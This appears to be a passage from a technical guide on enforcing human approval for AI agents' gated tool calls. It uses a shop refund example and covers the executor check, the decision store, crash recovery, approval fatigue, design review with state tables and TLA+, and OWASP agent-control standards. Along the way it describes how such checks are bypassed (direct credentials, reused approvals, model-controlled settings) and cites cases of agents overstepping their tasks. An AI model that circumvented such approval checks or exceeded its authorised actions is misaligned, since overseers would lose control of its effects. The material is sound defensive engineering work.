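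Wiz classified its finding as both CWE-61, for the symbolic link, and CWE-451, for the misleading prompt. Using both labels is helpful because the two weaknesses need different repairs. A coding agent that refuses to write outside the project could still show the wrong name for a file inside it.

The AgentCore flaw's classification is somewhat uncertain because trackr.live's analysis lists it as CWE-1287, while INCIBE lists the type as unavailable. Under either listing, someone who searched only for authorization flaws would miss this case, in which a caller could run tools without the model's involvement.

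The labels for Strands Agents Tools vary even more. Between July 15 and August 25, AWS published at least five bulletins about tools in this package that accepted a security-related setting from the model. It labeled the two consent flaws as problems with input to a language model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) labels a flaw involving a proxy setting in a web request tool as incorrect authorization. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) labels a flaw involving the field that separates one tenant's stored memories from another's as an insecure direct object reference. AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026) labels a flaw that let the model control a database connection as server-side request forgery, in which someone makes a server send requests it shouldn't.

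All five flaws let the model control something the operator or the platform should have decided. A developer who searched for only one of the four labels would miss most of them, but would find all five by searching for the package name and reading which arguments each repair removed from the model's control.

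## What design stops a tool from running without a decision?

A vendor's patch closes only the reported route. To protect a gated tool on every route, a platform needs one check that each call must pass just before it runs, and a reliable store of decisions for that check to use.

The idea is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

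- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson tested GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it worked on the program's behalf, for instance to read or write data. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

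An agent platform can fail in the same way. If the refund check is in the chat code, it doesn't run when a nightly job issues a refund. The whole platform is also too large for anyone to verify.

### One check inside the executor

The check belongs in the executor, right before the code that runs the tool. Calls from the chat, the resume address, the retry queue and any sub-agent then go through the same check, as long as none of them can reach the tool another way. The shop can ensure this by giving the payment company's credential only to the executor. If the nightly job has its own copy, it can pay a refund without going through the executor's check.

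*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this place the policy enforcement point. It treats harmless reads as needing authorization too, so the shop's order lookups should pass through the executor even though no supervisor reviews them.

Shell tools are harder to cover, since one approved command can start programs that the executor never checks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that confining processes and their access to resources covers routes that a framework's check on tool calls may miss. A shop that gives its agent a shell should run that shell in a sandbox that can't reach the payment company.

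To prevent tampering, the executor should run as a separate process under an account that the agent's tools can't use. The prototype of *Agenra*, the authorization language, separates the agent and monitor only as Python objects in one process, which doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. But *Agenra* goes further than most systems on the third requirement, because its core is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and starts the tools, so developers still have to trust that code.

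The list of tools that require a decision needs the same protection as the check itself. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a platform's descriptions of its tools are wrong. With correct descriptions, none of 9,584 security cases led to an unsafe action. When they marked tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 cases led to one.

### The decision store

The shop keeps its decisions in a separate database, the decision store, and limits what each program can do there. When the executor holds a call, it creates a pending record. Only the approval endpoint can enter a decision, and it must first verify the supervisor's identity. The executor can later mark the record as used.

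The model's tools, the customer's browser and the code that saves the session history have no write access. The history may mention that a supervisor approved the refund, so the model can tell the customer, but the executor ignores that text.

For the $480 sofa refund, the record could look like this after the supervisor approves.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record identifier | D-7731 |
| Shop and session | Shop 12, session 4096 |
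| Call identifier | Call 3 |
| Tool | Issue refund, version 5 |
| Arguments | Order S-2208, 48,000 cents, US dollars, card C-19 |
| Digest | Calculated from the shop, session, call identifier, tool and arguments |
| Requester | The customer's account |
| Decision | Approve |
| Approver | The supervisor's account |
| Times | Shown at 10:02, decided at 10:05, expires at 18:05 |
| State | Unused |

The approval includes the tool's version because a later version might do something else with the same arguments. Xu and colleagues include the versions of both the policy and the tool's schema. Their database also accepts only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so a repeated request returns the existing record instead of creating a new approval.

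### Why $4,800 doesn't match

Tool calls are usually written in JSON, a text format that can represent the same data in several ways. One program may put the order number before the amount, and another after it. A digest depends on every character, so the two versions would have different digests, and the executor would reject a refund that the supervisor had approved.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one standard form for JSON data to prevent this. The platform converts the data to that form and then calculates the digest, for example with SHA-256, which turns any text into a 256-bit value. The shop's tool takes the amount as a whole number of cents, which also avoids confusion between "480" and "480.00".

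The platform calculates the call's digest when it creates the record. Just before payment, the executor recalculates the digest from the call it is about to run. If anything has changed 48,000 cents to 480,000, the new digest doesn't match the stored one, and the executor rejects the call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that ties each confirmation to the SHA-256 digest of the complete call in this way.

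Anyone who knows the arguments can calculate their digest, so an attacker who could write to the decision store could enter the correct digest for $4,800. The protection therefore depends on both the digest and the store's access rules.

Converting calls to a standard form also doesn't match differently worded calls that have the same effect, such as a refund by order number and the same refund by invoice number. This is harmless when the executor compares a call with its approval, because a mismatch leads to a refusal, but the platform can miss duplicates when it looks for them. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for individual tools that convert equivalent calls to one form and tested them on 648 pairs of calls. The rules reduced the share of equivalent calls that escaped detection from 13.9% to 0.9% and never confused two calls with different effects.

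Facts outside a tool call can change while its arguments stay the same. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a race in which an agent validates a file or web page and then acts after it has changed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* cites ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual target before the decision and checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that target. In the sofa example, the executor should confirm that card C-19 still belongs to the customer and that nobody has already refunded the order by phone.

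### The check in pseudocode

The executor's check enforces the condition on decision records in a few lines:

```
run_gated_tool(session, call):
    call   = fixed_copy(call)
    record = store.load(session, call.id)

    if record is missing
       or record.decision is not "approve"
       or record.digest is not digest(session, call)
       or record.approver may not approve this call
       or record.expires_at has passed:
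           refuse

    changed = store.update(record.id,
                  set state = "used"
                  only if state is "unused"
                      and expires_at is in the future)

    if changed is not 1:
        refuse

    return tool.run(call, key = record.id)

on any error before tool.run: refuse
```

The copy in the first line prevents a hook or another thread from changing the arguments after the comparison. The tool must receive only that copy.

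The update has to check the state and change it in one atomic step, so no other operation can come between the two. If the code read the state first and wrote "used" a moment later, two workers could both find the record unused, which is the race condition behind the chair's double refund. With the atomic update, the database lets only one worker change the record. The other worker's update changes no records, so that worker refuses to run the tool.

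This also settles what happens if the supervisor withdraws her approval at the last second. Her withdrawal changes the record's state to "revoked", and the database processes that change and the executor's claim one at a time. If the withdrawal comes first, the executor can't claim the record; otherwise, the payment has already begun and she is too late to stop it.

Xu and colleagues built a system with this kind of step and had eight processes compete to use the approval for each of 282 actions. No approval was used twice. They also ran 28,200 trials, across two versions of the design, in which one process tried to withdraw an approval while another tried to use it, and found no violations.

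The paper compares its system with earlier ones that decide whether a call is permitted. Progent, a 2025 system that applies programmable rules to tool calls, let through 11% of the unauthorized actions in 282 test workflows, and two systems from 2026 let through less than 2%. But all three allowed every repeated use of a valid authorization. The comparison favors the newer system because the others weren't built to count uses, though it does show that a good permission rule can't replace the "used" mark.

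### A crash in the middle of a payment

The executor marks the approval record as used before it runs the tool. If it ran the tool first and crashed after paying a refund but before marking the record, the approval would still count as unused, and the next worker would pay the refund again.

Marking the record first causes a different problem. Suppose the executor marks the sofa record as used, sends the request to the payment company and crashes before saving a result. When it restarts, the platform can't determine whether the company has paid.

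The executor could stop and require a new approval, as *Agenra* does. This protects against a double payment only if the supervisor learns that the first attempt may have succeeded. Otherwise she may approve the same refund twice in good faith. The customer may also wait for money that the shop never sent.

The system can instead resend the request with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognize a repeat and return the earlier result. The key must come from the decision record, not from the model or the worker. A recovery program can then find used records that have no result and resend those requests with their original keys, without claiming the approval again.

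Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes on 12,000 schedules, covering twelve points of failure. They found duplicate effects only when the receiving service ignored the keys.

Keys have other limits. If the company deletes old keys after a few days, a later retry counts as a new request. Keys also don't prevent the executor from repeating a refund that an employee made by hand, and they don't correct a wrong amount. If a service doesn't support keys, the executor should look up the payment before retrying, or leave the case to a person if it can't look it up.

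The agent may also repeat a request on its own. In Xu and colleagues' study of uncertain outcomes, agents repeated an equivalent call in 39.8% of all runs, and in 58% of runs where the reply was lost. Each repeated call has a new call identifier, so the executor finds no decision for it and holds the call. The approval page should then show the supervisor that a similar refund is still unresolved.

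Since restoring a backup can revive used approvals, the shop should afterwards cancel every approval that appears unused and ask again.

### A central store or signed tokens

The executor can receive a decision as a signed token instead of looking it up. The approval service puts the record's main fields into a short message and adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The executor verifies the code, and any change to the fields makes the token invalid.

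Designs differ in what the token covers. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested one design whose code covers the tool's name, a scope and an expiry time, and a variant that covers a digest of the arguments. In the sofa example, only the variant would reliably distinguish $480 from $4,800. The system rejected all 452 attempts to reuse one of these tokens. But the test ran within one process, which could keep a record of the tokens it had received, and didn't cover restarts or multiple machines.

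Tokens still require stored state, because a signature proves that the approval service issued the token but not that the token is unused. Xu and colleagues compared a version with signed messages to one in which the executor asks a central server. Both versions used the same stored records, and they protected equally well against repeated use.

They differ in other ways.

| | Central decision store | Signed, single-use token |
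|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing an approval | The next check finds the change | The token stays valid until it expires, unless the executor also checks a list of withdrawn tokens |
| An outage | The executor can't read decisions, so gated calls wait | The executor can verify the signature but not whether another machine has used the token |
| Keys | The shop needs no signing key but must protect write access to the store | Anyone who steals the signing key can create approvals, so the shop must guard it and replace it from time to time |

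Some tokens use one shared secret for both signing and verifying, so any executor that can check an approval can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this because the executor needs only the public key, which can verify approvals but not sign them.

A company that runs its own executor gains little from tokens, and the central store is easier to get right. Tokens make more sense if another company runs the executor or if an outside auditor has to verify who approved what. The company can also sign the records in its central store for the auditor, and the store can still prevent approvals from being reused.

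### Delay and refusal

An extra check slows every call, but the measured delays are tiny compared with the hours a supervisor may take to decide. In the prototype by Xu and colleagues, issuing, claiming and completing an authorization took 0.92 milliseconds on average. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 authorization decisions by a system that also signs an audit record. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies and describes his own specification. The two figures come from different setups, so they don't show which design is faster.

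The agent doesn't have to stop while it waits for the approver. In *Agent-First Tool API*, it receives an identifier for the pending approval and can continue with other work until the answer arrives. When the platform refuses a call, it should also give the agent the reason. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks under attack and found that they safely completed 9 without the reason, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used it to plan again.

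A more serious objection is that the executor refuses every gated call when the decision store is down. The harm to the shop is limited, because refunds up to $100 need no decision and can continue, and larger ones would have waited for a supervisor anyway. It's worse for an agent whose gated actions are urgent, such as one that disconnects servers during a break-in.

The remedy is to let people act without the agent. A manager can issue an urgent refund on the payment company's own site, under her own name. A switch that turns off the executor's check would be more convenient, but it would also let any other waiting calls run. Under Anderson's rule, any program that runs while the monitor is suspended becomes part of the security mechanism and must be tamper-proof and small enough to test.

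### When people approve everything

The executor can verify that the supervisor approved the refund, but not that she read what she was approving. People get used to approval prompts and start approving without looking. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

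Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything. A plan also gives a person more to disagree with than a single command.

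A controlled experiment is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the early blocking rate was so low that fatigue can explain only part of the problem.

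Approval prompts often omit information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. A supervisor can judge a refund better from a prompt that shows the $480 amount, the sofa and the customer's earlier refunds than from one that shows only "issue refund, order S-2208".

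*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe, because a reviewer who has approved three hundred routine actions may miss the harmful one. This supports standing permissions for routine calls, but only narrow ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Claude Code's automated mode ignores these broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

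Standing rules don't necessarily make people more careful with the prompts that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some decided on every action, while others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

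The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for those who decided every time. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, only 15 ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when asked. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later. A session of 18 actions is too short to test the fatigue that builds up over hundreds, but the study is evidence against the assumption that fewer prompts automatically mean better review.

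Rules help most when they determine in advance which actions need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that bases this on location for file edits. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Writing anywhere else always requires approval, partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. Submitting a computing job also always requires approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

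The shop's $100 limit does the same with money by letting small refunds through without a prompt. The approval page for larger refunds should have no option to approve the rest of a run at once.

The shop shouldn't widen these permissions merely because supervisors keep approving requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so a long series of approvals may reflect habit more than trust.

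An automated reviewer could screen refunds before the supervisor sees them, but it also makes mistakes. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. For a refund that requires a supervisor, the executor should accept only her recorded decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

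The shop can use the decision store to notice when review is failing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. The sofa record includes when the page showed the request and when the decision was made, three minutes later. If a supervisor's usual review time drops to two seconds and she still approves nearly everything, the shop should send her fewer requests or have someone else share the work.

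## How does a design review find the missing check?

A shop can build a sound check into its executor and then add a program that bypasses it. In a design review, the team can notice the bypass before anyone builds the program. People who didn't write the design read it, ask what the system will do in particular situations, and record what the designers must change.

The reviewers have no code to run, so they examine the requirements, the diagrams, the list of credentials and the rules for handling failures. They look mainly for situations the designers didn't consider. Shoulder.dev's *Insecure Design (A06:2025)* describes attackers who bypass a business process because its designers missed some user paths or state transitions. Someone reading the finished code can easily overlook such a gap, because no line of code is wrong.

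Design flaws are also often costly to fix later, as eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* notes. The refund team can correct a design document by adding a sentence, but once the program is running, the team may also have to repair saved runs and ask customers to return money.

*Insecure Design*, a copy of OWASP's 2021 guidance, advises teams to involve security specialists from the start of a project and throughout its maintenance. It also tells teams to document the results in the user story, the short description of a feature that developers work from.

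### Drawing the refund platform

Suppose the shop's servers restart a few times a week, and some customers' conversations stop halfway. The refund team proposes a recovery worker, a background program that restarts interrupted runs. The central paragraph of the proposal reads:

> Every minute, the worker finds runs that have been silent for five minutes. It loads their saved state and runs any tool call that has no result. The executor may be on the server that crashed, so the worker has its own copy of the payment credential.

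The reviewers begin with threat modeling and first draw a data-flow diagram. It shows the people and outside companies involved, the programs, the platform's data stores, and arrows for the data that moves between them. For the shop, the people and companies are the customer, the supervisor and the payment company. The programs are the chat, the approval endpoint, the executor and the new worker. The data stores are the session history, the saved runs, the retry queue and the decision store.

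The reviewers then draw the trust boundaries, lines where data or requests pass between parts that shouldn't fully trust each other. One line separates the customer's browser from the shop's servers, and another separates the agent's tools from the decision store. A third surrounds the payment company, and until now only the executor's arrow has crossed it. The proposal adds an arrow directly from the worker to the payment company, bypassing the executor and its check.

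Reviewers can check each part of the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six types of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it at Microsoft in 1999, and its name comes from the initials of the six types.

| Threat | Meaning | A question about the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Can another program pose as the worker? |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Who can edit a saved run before the worker loads it? |
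| Repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | Will the log show that the worker restarted the refund? |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | Does the worker copy customers' messages into its log? |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Can one broken run stop the worker from recovering the others? |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | Can the worker pay a refund that the agent couldn't? |

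The answer to the last question is yes. The worker could pay a $480 refund without an approval after an ordinary restart, with no attacker involved. STRIDE encourages people to imagine an attacker, so a reviewer might conclude that the worker is safe because it is the shop's own program, only the shop's engineers can start it, and no outsider seems able to control it. To find the problem, reviewers have to ask what the worker does with a refund at each stage of the approval process.

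### Forty-two combinations

A gated call can reach the executor through any of six entry points and in any of seven states. The reviewers write down what should happen in each of the 42 combinations.

| Entry point | Proposed | Awaiting decision | Approved | Denied | Expired | Running | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live loop | Refuse | Refuse | May run | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
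| Resume request | Refuse | Refuse | May run | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| History replay | Refuse | Refuse | May run | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Crash recovery | Refuse | Refuse | May run | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Retry queue | Refuse | Refuse | May run | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sub-agent handoff | Refuse | Refuse | May run | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

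"May run" means the executor may start the call if the decision record passes every test, including the digest and the expiry time. "Refuse" means the executor must not start the call, though not always because something has gone wrong. In the live loop, for example, a newly proposed refund goes to the permission rules and then waits for the supervisor.

Only the six cells in the "approved" column permit a call to run. The other 36 require a refusal.

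All six rows are the same, so the entry point never affects whether a gated call may run. One rule in the executor can enforce the whole table. If developers write a separate rule for each entry point, they could get any of the six wrong.

The table is useful even though the rule is short, because the team has to compare its proposal with every cell. A designer who reads "gated calls need approval" will probably agree and move on. But if a reviewer asks what the worker does with a refund that the supervisor denied a second before the crash, the designer has to find the answer in the document.

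### The recovery worker's row

In the proposal's two examples, the worker continues an approved refund and skips a refund that already has a result. The team didn't discuss the other five states, so the reviewers mark those cells as undefined. They then work out what would happen if a developer followed the general instruction to run any call that has no result.

| State at the crash | Result if the team builds the proposal | What the design should require |
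|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The worker pays before the platform applies its permission rules | Apply the rules, then hold the refund |
| Awaiting decision | The worker pays without a decision | Keep waiting, and show the supervisor the request again |
| Approved | The worker pays, even if something has changed the amount since the approval | Send the refund to the executor for the usual check |
| Denied | The worker may pay a refund that the supervisor refused | Tell the agent about the refusal |
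| Expired | The worker may pay after the time limit | Tell the agent that the request expired |
| Running | The worker may pay a second time | Find out what happened to the original payment |
| Finished | The worker skips the refund | Skip the refund |

The "awaiting decision" cell exposes the missing check, because the worker treats the waiting refund as interrupted work and pays the $480.

When a refund is denied, the platform usually adds the refusal to the session history as the refund's result, so the model can read it. But if the server crashes after the approval endpoint stores the denial and before the platform updates the history, the refund looks unfinished. The same can happen when a request expires. These gaps may last only a fraction of a second, but a shop that handles thousands of refunds will eventually have a crash during one.

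Even the "approved" cell, which the team gave as an example, has a problem. Because the worker has its own credential, it bypasses the executor's digest comparison and would pay an altered amount.

The "running" cell is the hardest to fill because the payment company may have sent the money before the crash. The table requires the executor to refuse a new payment, but the worker can still settle the old one by looking it up or resending the request with its original key.

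*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses a similar problem for agents that obtain credentials or cloud computers. Its design requires the outside provider to offer a reliable way to look up how an operation ended. If the outcome remains unclear, the system keeps the new resource quarantined so the agent can't use it. For the shop, the equivalent is to leave the refund unresolved and ask an employee to contact the payment company.

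The reviewers also notice a problem with the five-minute rule. A run can be silent for five minutes because the payment company is slow, even though the server hasn't crashed. The worker and the original process could then handle the same refund at once. The table doesn't show this because it covers one entry point at a time.

### A model that searches the states

To find errors that depend on the order of events, reviewers can write a small formal model, a precise mathematical description of the design, in a language such as TLA+. They define the states and the steps that can change them, and a program called a model checker then tries every possible order of steps.

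For each call, the refund model needs the call's state, the supervisor's decision, and the number of payments sent. Each step holds, approves, denies, expires, pays, finishes or recovers a call. When an unused approval expires, the model changes the decision from "approve" to "expired".

The reviewers also write an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment:

```
SafePayment ==
    \A c \in Calls :
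        /\ paid[c] <= 1
        /\ paid[c] = 1 => decision[c] = "approve"
```

This means that for every call *c*, the platform has made at most one payment, and if it has made one, the decision is "approve". The symbol `\A` means "for all", `/\` means "and", and `=>` means "implies".

The worker's step, as the team proposed it, looks like this:

```
Recover(c) ==
    /\ state[c] # "finished"
    /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![c] = "running"]
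    /\ paid'  = [paid EXCEPT ![c] = @ + 1]
    /\ UNCHANGED decision
```

The first line inside the definition allows the step in any state except "finished", since `#` means "is not equal to". The next two lines change the call's state to "running" and add one payment. The model doesn't need a separate step for the crash because the worker can act at any time. This also covers the case where the worker treats a slow run as dead.

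The model checker finds a violation after one step, when the worker pays a refund that the model has only just proposed. Suppose the team then lets the worker act only if the decision is "approve". The checker now finds a longer sequence in which the platform holds the refund, the supervisor approves it, the executor pays it, and the worker pays it again. The new condition allows the second payment because the decision is still "approve" after the first.

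The team then changes the condition to `state[c] = "approved"`. The first payment moves the call to "running", so the worker can't start another, and the checker finds no violation.

That result depends on how the reviewers divide the work into steps. In their model, checking the state and making the payment are a single step, but a developer might write code that reads the state and claims the approval a moment later. If the reviewers split the step the same way, the checker finds the race condition that the executor's atomic update prevents.

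In the corrected model, one call has seven possible situations, two independent calls have 49, and ten have more than 282 million, so reviewers usually limit the model to two or three calls. This is often sufficient, since the double payment can occur with only one call and two processes.

Alloy, a language developed by Daniel Jackson's group at MIT, is better suited to questions about how records relate to each other. A reviewer could ask whether one decision record can match two refunds. Alloy then searches for an example up to a chosen size, such as three refunds and three records. If the design identifies approvals only by customer, Alloy would find an example in which the approval for a customer's rug refund also matches their sofa refund.

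A reviewer who knows the tools might write the refund model in an afternoon, but a team new to them will need longer. With a single worker, the table is enough to find the most serious problem. The model is worth writing when several processes can handle the same call or when a mistake would be expensive.

### Requirements, misuse cases and release

The reviewers turn their findings into requirements. Each requirement names the part of the software that must do the work:

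- The worker sends gated calls only to the executor and has no payment credential.
- The executor refuses a gated call in every state except "approved", whichever program sends it. It also refuses a call in a state it doesn't recognize.
- The database checks and claims each approval in one operation.
- If a call was running at the crash, the worker looks up the original payment. If the result is unclear, it passes the case to an employee.
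- If the decision store doesn't answer, the worker leaves the run paused and tries again later.

The requirement about unrecognized states matters because developers add states over time. If the shop later adds "needs a second approval", an executor that hasn't been updated should refuse calls in that state.

OWASP also recommends writing misuse cases. A use case describes something the system should do for a person, while a misuse case describes something the system must prevent. The refund team could write these:

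- The server restarts while a $480 refund is waiting for the supervisor. The worker loads the run and sends the refund to the executor. The executor refuses, and the supervisor still sees the request.
- The payment company sends $480, but the server crashes before it saves the result. The worker finds the original payment and doesn't start another.
- An employee who can edit saved runs changes the state of a refund to "approved". The executor reads the decision store, finds no approval and refuses.

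Only the last case involves a dishonest person. The other two are accidents, which a team may leave out if it thinks of misuse only as an attack.

Developers can turn each cell of the table into an automated test. The test puts a refund into one state, sends it through one entry point, and counts the requests that reach a fake payment company. In the "running" and "finished" columns, the fake company may already have received a request, so the test has to check that no new request arrives.

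The tests don't need a language model. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) uses a controller that issues the same specified request each time, to measure the execution checks independently of a model's behavior. If the shop tested with a language model and the model happened not to request a refund, a missing check would look like a successful refusal.

Crash tests need more care because the result depends on when the process stops. Zhu and Wang crashed their system at 15 points while it was activating a resource and at five while it was using one. The refund team could stop the executor before and after it claims the approval, after it sends the payment request, and after it receives the reply.

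The review ends with a condition for release. The team may switch on the worker only when all 42 tests and the crash tests pass and an engineer has confirmed that the worker's production account can't reach the payment company. The condition should also name the person who can grant an exception. Otherwise, a developer under deadline pressure may decide that a failing test isn't important.

### What OWASP's standards require

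In its guidance on Insecure Design, OWASP advises teams to use threat modeling for critical access control and business logic, and to agree on the correct flow and failure states while writing the user story. This supports the refund team's approach, but OWASP doesn't specify a diagram, a list of states or a passing result.

The OWASP Application Security Verification Standard, or ASVS, contains requirements that a tester can check in an application. It has three levels, and Level 3 is the strictest. Four requirements in version 5.0, which OWASP published in 2025, are especially relevant to refunds:

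- At Level 1, the application must process the steps of a business flow in the expected order, without skipping any.
- At Level 1, it must also enforce authorization in a trusted service, not in code that a user can change.
- At Level 2, it must not fail open, for example by processing a transaction after an error in its validation logic.
- At Level 3, high-value flows, such as large money transfers, must require approval from more than one user.

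A shop that aims for Level 1 could therefore pass without any supervisor approval. If it decides to require approval, the rule about the order of steps applies, but that rule refers to steps "for the same user", and the sofa refund involves both a customer and a supervisor. The shop should write its own requirement that names both people, so that a tester doesn't check only the customer's steps.

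Version 4.0 of the ASVS included a requirement for threat modeling at every design change. Version 5.0 focuses on the application itself and leaves out such processes, so passing it doesn't prove that a team reviewed its design.

OWASP's newest document in this area is the Agent Control Standard. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on September 2 that the standard's developers had donated it to the project. According to the project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies can act through them. It is meant to let a company use the same policy with different agent frameworks.

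*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes a standard in which the platform sends an action's details to a separate program, called a Guardian Agent, before the action runs. The Guardian Agent can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. Version 0.1.0 of the standard became public on May 27. It has a small mandatory core, and a company can add optional parts, such as a live inventory of components. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which helped found the standard and sells products that use it.

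The refund team could connect the executor's check to such a hook, but they would still have to fill in the 42 cells themselves. According to Fogel, the standard provides a shared interface and leaves the implementation to each vendor. A company could use the interface correctly and still write a policy that permits a refund awaiting a decision. Fogel lists hooks for tool calls, memory, sub-agents and other events, but a worker that contacts the payment company directly makes no tool call for the platform to intercept.

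If the Guardian Agent answers "modify" and changes a refund after the supervisor has approved it, the amount is no longer the one she approved. The platform should therefore apply any changes before she sees the request.

Reviewers should also check what information the hook supplies. In OWASP's sample code for a related project, the Agent Observability Standard, the Guardian Agent receives the tool's name, its parameters and the session, but no call identifier. The code is only an illustration, but a developer who copied it for the shop would need to add an identifier to tell identical refunds apart.

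Blocking also depends on how far each framework has implemented the standard. The roadmap in *Agent Control Standard*, a developer's copy of the project's files, schedules "deny and modify" support in two common agent protocols for version 3. The roadmap may be out of date, so the team should test whether its platform stops a denied call.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a different project with the same initials, describes software that receives a complete snapshot of the situation and a policy, then returns a verdict for the platform to enforce. The software refuses by default when something fails, but it stores nothing between decisions, so the shop would have to include in each snapshot whether the platform had already used the approval. A design document should therefore specify which "ACS" it means.

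### Questions and evidence

A designer may believe that every refund goes through the executor, but the reviewers need evidence they can inspect. When some of that evidence won't exist until the developers have written code, the reviewers record the question and add the evidence to the condition for release.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which programs can reach the payment company? | The production list of credentials and network permissions |
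| What happens to a call in each state at each entry point? | The completed table and its 42 tests |
| Who can write an approval? | The decision store's permissions, and a test in which the agent's account fails |
| What does the supervisor's approval cover? | A saved copy of the approval page beside the arguments in the decision record |
| What happens if nobody sets an approval policy? | A test with the setting missing |
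| What happens if the decision store is down? | A test that disconnects it |
| Does a denial stop the payment? | The executor's own log of the refusal |
| Does a monitoring product block calls or only record them? | A test that sends a forbidden call |
| Can the team tell whether an interrupted payment went through? | The payment company's rules on repeated requests, and the crash tests |

Reviewers can easily skip asking what happens when no policy is set, because the team intends to set one. Rivet, which makes software for running agents, documents a default permission policy that allows every request. A developer can subscribe to the session's events without turning on approvals, and a reviewer who sees the subscription in a diagram could wrongly assume that the agent waits for a person's approval.

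A stored denial doesn't prove that a payment was stopped. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an unfinished IETF draft, explains that one component may decide to stop an action, another may send the instruction, and a third may deliver it. The receiving program may then apply the instruction, reject it or fail to apply it. So the reviewers also need the log of the executor, the component that could have made the payment.

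*guardscope* (2026) describes an analysis that reads a monitoring product's source code and predicts which of 15 paths for an agent's actions the product can check. It also identifies whether the product blocks actions or only observes them. The analysis treats each agent separately, on the assumption that a company can attach a control to every agent. The refund team would still have to review the handoff between agents, because an approval requirement can disappear when a sub-agent receives the tool.

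### Changes that reopen the review

A review covers only the design the reviewers read. The team should list in advance which changes require another review, because each one may seem too small to need it when it comes up.

A new entry point adds a row to the table, and a new state adds a column. If the shop lets employees restart refunds from a mobile app, the table grows from 42 cells to 49, and the team has to define and test the seven new ones. Reviewers can usually concentrate on the new cells, unless the change also affects an existing route. For example, a worker that puts failed calls into the retry queue affects both the crash recovery and retry rows.

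Adding a gated tool doesn't change the size of the table, but the answers may differ. Suppose the shop adds a tool that issues store credit. If the service behind it doesn't recognize repeated requests, the team needs another way to handle a call that was running when the crash happened. The reviewers also have to decide who may approve credit and what the approval page must show.

What a tool lets an agent do can change even if the tool's definition doesn't. In Zhu and Wang's example, the provider may answer an authorized request for a cloud computer with one that has limited read access or one attached to a much more powerful account, and the purchase record can be identical in both cases. If a tool can return credentials or create accounts, the team should review what the agent can do with them.

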